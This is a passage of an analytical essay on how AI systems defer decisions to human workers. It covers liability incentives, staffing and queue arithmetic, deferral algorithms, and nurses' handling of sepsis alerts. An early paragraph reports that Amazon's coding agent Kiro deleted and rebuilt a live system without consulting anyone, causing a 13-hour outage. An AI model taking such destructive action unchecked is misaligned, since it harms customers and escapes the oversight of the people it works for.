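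De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often the fault lies in a system's design. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, they used a language model to find workplace incidents in a public database of AI failures. They then compared the AI's traits, such as whether it was imaginative or practical, with those 202 workers said they would want for the same task. A mismatch had contributed to about 83% of the incidents the researchers could analyse, and they attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers.

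The 74% gives critics only weak evidence about who was at fault in any particular incident, because it isn't based on what the makers of the failed systems did. The researchers surveyed 197 other developers and counted a task against developers if the respondents preferred the trait that had caused the trouble. The result suggests that developers and workers want different things from AI, which could well lead to failures.

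Medsker and Virmani give a more direct example of a company blaming a worker. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. But Kiro had not deferred to the engineer or anyone else before acting, so companies evidently don't need a review step to blame a worker.

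### An invented example of over-deferral

The economic version of the argument holds even if nobody wants a scapegoat. In an invented example, a bank uses a system to screen transfers, and a wrong decision costs the customer $10,000. On a certain type of transfer, the system is wrong 2% of the time, while a hurried reviewer, who costs $20 per case, is wrong 3% of the time.

If the system keeps the case, the expected harm is 2% of $10,000, or $200. If it defers, the expected harm is $300 and the review adds $20, for a total of $320. Society is better off if the system decides. The firm's own costs depend on which errors it has to pay for:

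| | Cost to society | Cost to a firm liable only for the system's errors | Cost to a firm liable for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System keeps the case | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| System defers | $320 | $20 | $320 |

A firm that pays only for the system's errors will defer the case, which saves it $180 but leaves everyone together $120 worse off, while a firm that also pays for the person's errors will keep it. The first firm is in effect using a learning-to-defer objective that counts the cost of consulting the person but not the person's mistakes.

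Partial liability can be enough to cause the problem. Let $s$ be the share of the harm from reviewers' errors that the firm expects to pay. Deferring then costs it $20 plus $s$ times $300, so it will defer if

$$20+300s<200$$

which means that $s$ is below 0.6. A firm that expected to pay for half of its reviewers' errors would still send them cases that the system handles better.

Liability also affects the quality of the review. Suppose a careful review costs $60 and is wrong 1% of the time. Its total cost is $160, which makes it the best option for society, and a firm liable for both kinds of error would choose it. A firm liable only for the system's errors would still choose the hurried review, because it would save $40 and pay for none of the extra mistakes.

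Employers are often liable both for their own use of a system and, through vicarious liability, for many of their employees' mistakes. Similarly, a merchant that bears its own fraud losses loses the money whether the model or an analyst approved the purchase. These employers gain little financially from shifting responsibility for an error from the system to an employee. Their reputation might still benefit, for example if a hospital can present a missed sepsis case as one nurse's lapse and leave its alert threshold unchanged.

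Vendors are usually better protected than employers because they don't employ the reviewer, and their contracts may leave the final decision and responsibility for it to the customer. Vendors therefore have the strongest incentive to defer too much, but the customer often sets the threshold, as hospitals do with Epic's sepsis model. A vendor can still influence the outcome through its suggested settings or by selling a product that only makes recommendations.

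### Does blame show intent or harm?

Defenders of deferral can accept much of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. A company may defer because its model is unreliable on certain cases, because the law requires a review, or because a union asked for one. Any blame that then falls on workers may be foreseeable but unintended. In the example above, if the hurried reviewer were wrong only 1% of the time, deferring would cost society $120 instead of $200, and both firms would defer. An outsider who saw only that a firm deferred could not tell whether it did so to protect the public or itself.

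Human review can also improve outcomes even when reviewers are blamed unfairly. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that adding a person made things worse. The reviewers could have shielded the agency from blame and still protected some claimants.

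To show that shielding was the purpose, critics would need evidence of how companies made their choices. The most direct evidence would be internal documents, especially if they showed that managers saw a review step as a way to limit liability, or kept it knowing that reviewers lacked the time to do it properly. Contracts could also help. A clause that makes the customer responsible for final decisions is ambiguous by itself, since the customer may really be in control, but it would be more suspicious if the vendor also withheld information the customer's staff needed to judge a case.

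Threshold settings may offer a better test, because companies can't easily give another reason for them. If a firm began to defer more cases after its liability changed, while the accuracy of the model and the staff stayed the same, protection from lawsuits would be a plausible reason. Deferring the cases with the largest potential damages, even where the system was more accurate than the reviewers, would also suggest this motive. Caution about serious harm could not justify those deferrals, because the reviewers would cause more harm than the system.

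It is easier, at least for the company, to find out whether deferral makes outcomes worse. The company can record what the system would have decided on each deferred case and compare that with the reviewer's decision once the truth is known. For payments, it would also have to let through a small random sample of the purchases it would otherwise decline. If the system's decisions were right more often than the reviewers', the company would know it was deferring too much, whatever its reasons for doing so.

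## The view that the result depends on how the work is organised

Two companies that use the same system could get different results when they compare their reviewers with it. If one gives its reviewers six minutes for each deferred case and the other gives them 90 seconds, reviewers may outperform the system at the first company but not at the second. People who take this third view want to know how many people are on the shift, what those people are allowed to decide, and which cases they get. They see little point in asking whether deferral is good or bad in general.

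This view differs from the other two because it implies that a deployer can turn a helpful deferral policy into a harmful one without changing the model or the threshold.

### An example with 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a fraud department receives 9,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones a month. The staff are right on 98% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, so they make 180 errors on the easy cases and 200 on the hard ones, or 380 in total. The department then installs a system that decides the easy cases, gets 99% of them right, and passes the hard ones to the staff. The system makes 90 errors and the staff still make 200, so the total falls to 290 and customers are better off.

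The staff's recorded error rate has risen from 3.8% to 20%, although nobody's judgment has changed. An employer that sets accuracy targets, as platforms do for moderators, would have to reset them, because the team can no longer meet a 95% target that it used to meet.

As with the Serengeti pictures, the workload falls by less than the number of cases. If an easy case takes one minute and a hard one takes six, the original work took 250 hours, and the hard cases, a tenth of the total, took 100 of them. The system therefore removes 90% of the cases but only 60% of the working time.

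Suppose the department had ten people, each spending 25 hours a month on these cases. It now needs four to give each hard case six minutes. A manager who looks only at the number of cases might keep one person, who would have 90 seconds for each hard case. If the hurry lowers accuracy on those cases to 65%, total errors rise to 440, more than before the department bought the system.

| | People | Minutes per hard case | System's errors | Staff's errors | Total errors |
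|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 10 | 6 | 0 | 380 | 380 |
| Deferral, staff cut by 60% | 4 | 6 | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Deferral, staff cut by 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 90 | 350 | 440 |

The break-even point is an accuracy of 71% on the hard cases. The system avoids 90 errors on the easy cases, so the staff can make up to 90 more on the hard ones before customers lose out, and 90 errors in 1,000 cases is nine percentage points. In general, deferral reduces the number of errors as long as

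$$d<\frac{E}{H}\,g$$

where $E$ and $H$ are the numbers of easy and hard cases, $g$ is the accuracy gained on easy cases by letting the system decide them, and $d$ is the accuracy lost on hard cases. Here the limit is 9 times one point. If a fifth of the cases were hard, it would be only four points, so a department with more difficult work has less room to cut corners. The figure of 65% is a guess, and a real department would have to measure what hurrying does to its staff. The example also assumes that the system separates easy cases from hard ones perfectly, which no real system does.

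Limited authority can do similar damage even when staff have enough time. Suppose the department keeps four people, but each hard case arrives with a provisional answer from the system, and these answers are right 60% of the time. Overriding an answer requires a supervisor's approval, so staff who disagree give way half the time. On a yes-or-no question, their accuracy is then 70%, halfway between the system's 60% and their own 80%. The total is 390 errors, ten more than without the system. The call screeners in Allegheny County were in a similar position, and saved their disagreements for the families that seemed to need them most.

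### Why a few more alerts can make a long queue

Staffing also affects how long each case waits, and the wait can grow much faster than the number of cases. Take an analyst who clears an average of 10 alerts an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from an alert's arrival to the analyst's decision is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

hours, where $\mu$ is the number of alerts the analyst can clear in an hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. With 8 arrivals an hour, the average is half an hour. With 9.5, it is two hours. An increase of about 19% in arrivals has quadrupled the delay, and the average number of unfinished alerts has gone from 4 to 19. At 10 an hour, the queue never settles down.

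This happens because alerts arrive irregularly and the analyst can't use idle time from quiet periods to handle later alerts. Only spare capacity protects against delays, and it has shrunk from 2 alerts an hour to 0.5. Deferred cases queue in the same way. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, handling times vary a lot, and conditions stay the same for a long time. A bank's alert queue won't match it exactly, and bursts of fraud would make the delays worse.

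The employer has several ways to shorten the wait. A second analyst would cut it from two hours to less than eight minutes, but both analysts would then be idle slightly more than half the time, which a manager may see as waste. If two analysts each have a separate queue with 9.5 arrivals an hour, merging the queues would cut the average wait to about one hour at no cost. The analyst could also spend five minutes on each alert instead of six, which would cut the average to 24 minutes. Hurrying is the easiest option because nobody has to approve it, and any loss of accuracy will show up later in the analyst's own record.

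### What an uneven mix does to accuracy

A deferral policy changes both the number of cases people receive and the proportions of different kinds. Pesenti and colleagues designed their galaxy experiment to test whether the proportions alone affect how well people do. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab during the task. Each person classified 150 pictures of galaxies that a deferral method had passed on as smooth or not smooth. The share of smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All three groups saw pictures from the same two pools, so no group had harder pictures of either kind. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

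People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy they saw most. They recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when those were rare, 72% when the mix was even and 62% when most were smooth, though the gap between 79% and 72% was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either uneven one. In the fraud department, a loss of ten points on the hard cases would cancel the benefit of deferral, even with all four people in place.

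The result is surprising because earlier research on airport screening and mammography found the opposite, that people miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suspect the kind of self-doubt seen in multiple-choice exams, where students grow wary after answering "B" several times in a row. In the two uneven groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong.

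That pattern could partly arise without any self-doubt. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a switch to "not smooth" is usually a mistake whatever the reason for it, and long runs are more likely to be runs of "smooth". The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so the cause is still uncertain.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to professionals. The participants were lay people who had seen six examples of each kind and earned £1.20, plus a £5 bonus for the best 15. An experienced radiologist expects most scans to be normal and may not be troubled by a long run of them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, which would take almost no effort, but they did not test this.

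The mix of cases in a real queue depends partly on the model's training data. In the chest X-ray data, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, and the deferral methods passed on a disproportionate share of such cases. If the test images had the same proportion, these cases would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred images, so a radiologist would still see mostly images without a collapsed lung. The shift was much larger in a set of social media posts. When the researchers removed most of the training examples of one category, its share of the deferred posts rose from about half to about nine-tenths. A platform that has few training examples of some kind of post could send its moderators almost only posts of that kind.

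### Algorithms that limit each person's cases

Some researchers have started to build working conditions into the deferral policy. In DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues for routing fraud alerts, the deployer specifies how many cases each analyst can take in a batch, such as a day's work, because a load that is reasonable over a month can still be too much on a given day.

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with synthetic analysts. In one of the six scenarios, where false alarms cost least and the system flagged fewer cases, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The standard version assigns each analyst exactly as many cases as their capacity, so an analyst with a capacity of 100 gets 100 cases. The researchers note that a deployer could treat capacity as a maximum instead.

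An earlier benchmark gives more reason to doubt that matching cases to people always helps. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 fraud analysts with different strengths and biases and tested ways of assigning cases to them, including on days when half the team was absent. When the team included all types of analysts, random assignment beat both methods that tried to predict who would be right. The researchers suspect that their data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them. Matching did better with some teams of simpler analysts, whose mistakes were easier to predict. The researchers also stress that simulated analysts can't replace real ones, and that a working system would need data from real staff.

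Random assignment also gives every analyst a similar mix of cases, so the employer can compare their records fairly, a benefit that error costs don't measure. In the DeCCaF paper, Alves and colleagues warn that a system like theirs might send the hardest cases to the best analyst, which would damage that analyst's record and make others look better than they are. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases from time to time and judging them on those.

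Judging analysts on randomly chosen cases would be fairer but slow. In the fraud department, an analyst would need two and a half hours to review 100 such cases and would make about four errors, too few to tell a good analyst from an average one. The employer could instead compare analysts on cases of similar difficulty, if it recorded how difficult each case was.

### Algorithms that allow for tiredness

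A limit on the number of cases treats the last one of the day like the first. FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, also keeps count of how many cases the person has handled in the session. It assumes that after $n$ cases their accuracy is

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}a_0+(a_{\max}-a_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_p}\right)^{2} & \text{if } n\le n_p\\[2ex] a_{\min}+\dfrac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{k(n-n_m)}} & \text{if } n>n_p\end{cases}$$

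The person starts at accuracy $a_0$, reaches a peak of $a_{\max}$ after $n_p$ cases, and then declines towards $a_{\min}$. The decline is half complete at $n_m$ cases, and $k$ determines how steep it is. In one set of values the researchers use, for a session of 200 cases, the person starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and close to 70% after 120.

Because each deferral makes the next one slightly less reliable, the system has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues trained it by rewarding every correct final decision, whether it came from the model or the person. In tests with simulated people, it beat four existing methods on four sets of images by one to three points on their main measure. It still did better when they replaced the assumed decline with a published one, in which the share of abnormalities that radiologists found in mammograms fell from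 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

Tiredness can make people less accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who missed a critical diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when about 50 was typical. But participants in the galaxy experiment were as accurate at the end of their 150 pictures as at the start, so a standard fatigue curve could be quite wrong for a particular job.

FALCON also does less for tired people than its purpose suggests. The deployer sets a minimum and a maximum for the person's share of the cases, and the training penalises the system for going below the minimum. To have people decide about 60% of the cases, for example, the researchers set the limits at 55% and 65%. An exhausted person will therefore still get roughly the planned number. In the model, every case also adds the same amount of fatigue, so 100 one-minute cases count as much as 100 six-minute ones, and breaks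 are not included. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty should count and plan to include it.

Mou and colleagues' system checks whether a person's recent decisions were correct and sends them fewer cases when they seem to be slipping, without assuming a performance curve. This can pick up declines that ordinary checks miss. In a set of image labels, the researchers found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points in the second half of the session.

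The drawback is that the system needs a running record of each person's mistakes. It uses the latest result, so an error just before lunch can still count against an analyst who comes back rested, until someone checks another of their decisions. Both teams also mention measuring fatigue more directly, through biomarkers or other signs. An employer could use such data to offer people a break or to discipline them.

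### Algorithms that respond to the queue

A fixed threshold sends the same kinds of posts to review whether 10 moderators are working or 100. Lykouris and Weng avoid this by weighing expected harm against congestion. Suppose the classifier's decision on a certain kind of post would cause an average of 0.5 units of harm an hour, and people view such posts for 24 hours, so the expected harm is 12 units. If the platform treats one unit of harm as equal to one place in the queue, it will send the post to review as long as no more than 12 similar posts are waiting. On a quiet night, nearly all such posts would get a review, while during a surge most would not.

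When a moderator becomes free, the platform picks a post from the kind with the most waiting, favouring kinds that are quick to review. Lykouris and Weng compare the losses under this approach with those of an idealised policy that has the same staff but no delays. If posts stay in view four times as long, the upper limit they prove on the extra loss only doubles, whereas the extra loss from using only the classifier, or from sending everything to moderators, can quadruple.

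*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a large language model that can pass questions to human experts. The model answers each question 20 times, and the system measures confidence by how much the answers agree. It defers if the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the cost of consulting an expert plus the delay that one more question would cause. As the queue grows, the model has to be less reliable before the system will defer. When the queue is full (eight questions in the experiments), the system gives the model's answer, however doubtful it is.

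The penalties the deployer chooses strongly affect which answers experts review. The experiments set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a consultation, and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting. Given those penalties and the experts' speed, the best possible policy never defers an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the experts are idle. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger of two models was right 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed. The best policy would release all of those answers without review, including the 21% that were wrong.

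Both methods also send people some cases so that the system can learn. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm gets feedback on the model's accuracy only when an expert checks the answer, so it initially treats the model as unreliable and defers more at first. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place at the front of the queue for a post that would help the classifier learn. Moderators may therefore spend some of their limited time on posts that matter less in themselves.

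Both models assume that a reviewer always gets a case right, so they don't account for the effects of hurrying. In the fraud department, hurrying caused all the damage from understaffing. In these models, a smaller team would lead only to longer waits and fewer deferrals.

### Do these methods protect staff or only throughput?

In all of these methods, the employer decides how many people to provide, and the algorithm makes the best use of them. In the fraud department with one person left, a system that responded to the queue could send that person only 250 hard cases, which would take 25 hours at six minutes each. The person would make 50 errors. The system would decide the other 750 hard cases itself and, if it is right on 60% of them, make 300 errors. With its 90 errors on the easy cases, the total is again 440.

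Customers are no better off than with the hurried reviewer, although a good algorithm could improve the total somewhat by choosing the 250 cases where the person helps most. The method does protect the reviewer, who has time to work properly and has 50 errors on record instead of 350. But it also removes the backlog that would show the team is too small. The employer could correct this by reporting how many cases the system would have deferred if more reviewers had been available.

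The protection also depends on how the employer measures capacity. With the department's original mix, 300 cases a day took one person seven and a half hours. If all the cases are hard, 75 fill the same time, so a limit of 300 would not prevent overload. A limit in minutes would adjust to the new mix. Lykouris and Weng partly allow for this, since review times in their model depend on the kind of post. None of these methods accounts for distress or blame, so a system could stay within every limit and still give one moderator all the most disturbing posts.

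Critics of deferral reasonably reply that staffing isn't independent of the technology. Companies often buy these systems to employ fewer people, so a well-staffed version may rarely exist in practice. On these figures, the department could compromise by cutting its hours by 60% and still make fewer errors than before, but nothing in the system prevents a manager from cutting further.

The cost of errors might deter a department from cutting staff. If an hour of work costs $40, going from four people to one saves the department $3,000 a month and adds 150 errors. The cut loses money if each extra error costs the department more than $20, but it still looks like a saving if customers bear most of the cost.

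## Nurses: who must answer an alert, and who may refuse it?

Hospital nurses mostly receive alerts rather than deferrals. When a model flags a patient, the hospital's protocol determines what the nurse must do, how quickly, and whose permission the nurse needs to do something else. A hospital can therefore change a nurse's workload and authority without altering the model.

### From the score to the bedside

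Epic's current sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes the hospital's threshold, an alert appears that someone must answer. In San Diego, the alert went to whichever nurse next opened the chart. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at a 1,050-bed hospital in Romania. A model there watches for any serious deterioration and alerts the ward's nursing station, but only nurses with a special role in the records system may answer. On the 16 wards studied, 138 of 311 nurses had this role, typically shift coordinators and senior nurses. The others could see the alerts but did not document a response.

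Other hospitals have a remote team that passes alerts to the ward. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. While the nurse is checking on one patient, a "virtual nurse" interrupts with an instruction to check another who is at risk of falling. The nurse never learns the virtual nurse's name or location.

After an alert, the nurse usually has to examine the patient, start the protocol, inform a physician and record what happened. Nurses can often start a protocol on their own authority but may need someone else's agreement to depart from it.

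### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* includes an account from Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart was listening to the ambulance crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's computer system. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

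Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. Hart explained this, but the charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the sepsis alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

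Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis. Hart refused the standard treatment because it didn't suit this patient, and the fluids could have harmed her even if the alert was correct. A more accurate model would therefore not have prevented the argument, but a change to the protocol could have, such as requiring a check for kidney failure before anyone gave fluids.

Hart was also lucky that a physician was close enough to hear, because the charge nurse outranked Hart and had already rejected the objection.

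### Melissa Beebe and the blood test

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, complied with an alert that she believed was wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the system flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure that it had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. But she said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that a nurse who turned out to be wrong could face discipline. Beebe drew the patient's blood despite the added cost and the risk of infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

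UC Davis gave a different account of its rules. It said the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses did not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who strongly disagreed should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees with the alert has to involve a physician, while a nurse who agrees can just draw the blood. Complying is therefore quicker, especially on a busy night. The hospital's exception for blatant violations also leaves nurses unsure how a manager will classify a mistake. Still, neither Beebe nor Hart reported being punished, so these cases are evidence of pressure to comply, not of discipline.

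There is a good argument for making blood tests the default. Suppose that acting on a correct alert brings a benefit $B$, acting on a false one does harm $C$, and the alert is correct with probability $p$. Acting is worthwhile if

$$\frac{B}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If one alert in five is correct, acting on an alert is justified only when the benefit to a patient with sepsis is more than four times the harm to a patient without it. A blood test easily meets this standard for most patients, since early treatment of sepsis can save a life. But if a nurse has good reason to think the chance of sepsis is only 2%, the benefit has to be more than 49 times the harm, and the harm is greater for a patient who is vulnerable to infection. Giving fluids to a dialysis patient is even harder to justify. A single rule that is right on average can therefore be wrong for particular patients, including those Hart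 and Beebe were treating.

National Nurses United, an American union that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses about such conflicts. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% said AI had prompted them to make care or staffing choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The nurses who could not override it were about 7% of everyone surveyed. Nurses who were unhappy with AI may have been more likely to respond.

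Some nurses have the opposite problem. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. The right to override it does little for nurses who don't think to use it.

### How often sepsis alerts are right

Nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts are consistent with the measured performance of Epic's original sepsis model, released in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63), compared with 50% for guessing.

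Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that, at the standard alert settings, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, about 70 would have sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag roughly 170 patients without sepsis, bringing the total flagged to nearly a fifth of all patients.

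Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. According to EHRIntelligence, the university's hospital had already paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported problems with them.

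The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, is clearly better than the first. When Wong and colleagues set both to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis. The new version flagged about half as many patients for each real case. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, without tuning it to local patients. The last column of this table is calculated from the other figures and the rate of sepsis in each study.

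| Study | Epic version | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | All patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | 33% | 12% | about 19% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second | 60%, set in advance | 13–26% | about 5–19% |
| *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* | Second | 62% | 14.5% | about 14% |

Counting patients understates the burden, because one patient can set off many alerts. In Boston, researchers found about 6 false alarms for every correct one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within 12 hours.

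Silencing repeat alerts reduces the workload but can hide an important alert. In the Boston data, muting the model for eight hours after each alert lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers think that early false alarms silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. The San Diego hospitals mute alerts after a nurse responds, which in principle carries the same risk.

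These studies counted the alerts a model would produce but did not measure how long nurses spent on them. In Boston, the model ran silently, so no nurse saw its output. The number of alerts per nurse also varies widely. Nurses in the Romanian study reviewed an average of 4.3 alerts per shift, while those in San Diego received 1.65 per month.

### Alerts from a central team and the BioButton

Most of what is known about how much time alerts take comes from nurses' accounts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Evaluating them took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its AI tools,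 and that care teams make the decisions.

If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are far more accurate than Epic's sepsis alerts, although they may cover other kinds of deterioration. In that case, the burden comes mostly from the work each alert requires. In National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), Mitchell described spending close to an hour following up false alerts. For each one, Mitchell had to call the attending physician, and then both of them wrote a report. Kaiser could reduce that work without improving the model, for example by accepting a one-line note when the nurse finds the patient well.

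Mitchell also said the system missed the patients who were really in trouble, and that asking other nurses whether they had any concerns was a better way to find them. Beebe made a similar complaint about Epic's sepsis alerts, which never went off for some patients Beebe sent to intensive care. That is plausible, given the original model's 33% detection rate. But nurses are likely to remember the patients a system missed, and they may never learn which of their own patients it would have caught earlier.

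UC Davis tried another monitoring tool, the BioButton, in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Patients wore the small silicone sensor on their chests, and it continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to alerts. Beebe said managers had few clear answers.

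According to Beebe, managers said the device could help detect hemorrhagic strokes, a particular danger for these patients. Beebe objected that its three measurements change late in such a stroke, and that it didn't track earlier signs such as slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up. The alerts reported a change in vital signs without enough detail to act on, and Beebe often followed them up and found nothing.

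UC Davis dropped the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. The pilot supports the nurses' doubts, but it also shows a hospital testing a product alongside its usual monitoring and then dropping it.

Some hospitals have built alerts around nurses' judgment instead. Concern, a model developed at Columbia University, estimates a patient's risk from how often and in what way nurses check on the patient. Early results suggested that it warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The model could underestimate risk on short-staffed wards, where nurses check on everyone less often. At Our Lady of the Lake Health, nurses and physicians redesigned the emergency department's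 Epic sepsis alerts around two screening questions (Hatfield, 2025).

### What nurses must document

Answering an alert also creates paperwork, and the Romanian study is unusual because it checked that paperwork. The hospital's rules gave nurses five duties when they used the deterioration model. Tănase and colleagues had auditors examine 10 randomly chosen alerts for each of 87 nurses, from December 2025 to February 2026.

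| Duty | Nurses who always met it |
|---|---|
| Record that a person verified the output before acting on it | 85.1% |
| Record the name and version of the AI tool | 75.9% |
| Note that the patient was told about the AI's role, where required | 80.5% |
| Report implausible outputs as incidents | 73.6% |
| Keep patient data out of unapproved AI tools | 93.1% |

Only 44 nurses (50.6%) met every duty that applied in all 10 cases. A single missing version number was enough to fail. Of the 870 responses, 76% were fully compliant. If lapses had been spread evenly among the nurses, only about 6% of them would have complied fully in all 10 cases. Some nurses evidently followed the rules almost all the time, while others regularly left something out.

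The duty to report implausible outputs makes nurses partly responsible for the model's quality control. By the auditors' definition, 148 of the 870 alerts were implausible, for example because all the patient's recorded vital signs were normal. Of the 61 nurses who received at least one such alert, 38 reported every one they received. The hospital needs these reports to find out how often the model is wrong, but they add work for nurses who have just dealt with a false alarm.

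Of the nurses trained in AI rules, 70.3% met every duty, compared with 36.0% of the others. The trained nurses also had higher qualifications and more positive attitudes to AI, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike. Scores on a test of legal knowledge predicted compliance more strongly, but some of that link is unsurprising because the test and the audit drew on the same rules. Nurses who handled more alerts were no less compliant.

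The audit did not assess whether nurses treated patients correctly or how much time the paperwork took. The hospital set the rules itself, because the European Union has postponed the corresponding legal duties for this kind of device until August 2028. A complete record can protect a nurse by proving that they checked the patient, but gaps in the record can count against a nurse even if they gave good care. The hospital gave extra training to the six nurses who had put patient data into unapproved tools and did not discipline them.

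### Two ways to be wrong

A nurse can be at fault for following a false alert or for dismissing a correct one. In *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (Henderson Betkus, Banner and colleagues, 2026), 77.7% of 202 respondents had concerns about professional accountability if they accepted a wrong AI recommendation, and 73.8% if they dismissed a correct one. With both figures above 70%, many nurses must have had both concerns, so they would not be reassured by a rule to always accept the AI's recommendations or always dismiss them.

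The survey ran between April and July 2023 and covered nurses in fields such as home care and public health. Only about half were in direct care, and respondents answered a general question rather than describing alerts they had handled. The results therefore show what nurses fear but don't measure how often they are blamed.

*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns among 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul. The nurses discussed invented scenarios, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. One said that if nurses followed such advice without questioning it and harmed a patient, "the fault is ours". The nurses wanted the authority to question, delay or override recommendations. Most rarely used AI at work, so they too were mainly describing what they expected.

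The nurse's answer can also affect what the physician does next. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study done with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the sepsis care process. This makes individual records hard to interpret. If a nurse doesn't pass on an alert, the physician may look slow. If the nurse passes it on and the physician does nothing, the nurse may still have to explain why treatment was late.

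A randomised trial could separate the effect of a nurse's call from the effect of how ill the patient looked, which was not possible with the San Diego figures. One trial registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes assigning hospital patients to four groups, with sepsis alerts going to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. Those alerts use a simple set of clinical criteria, so the results may not fully apply to AI models.

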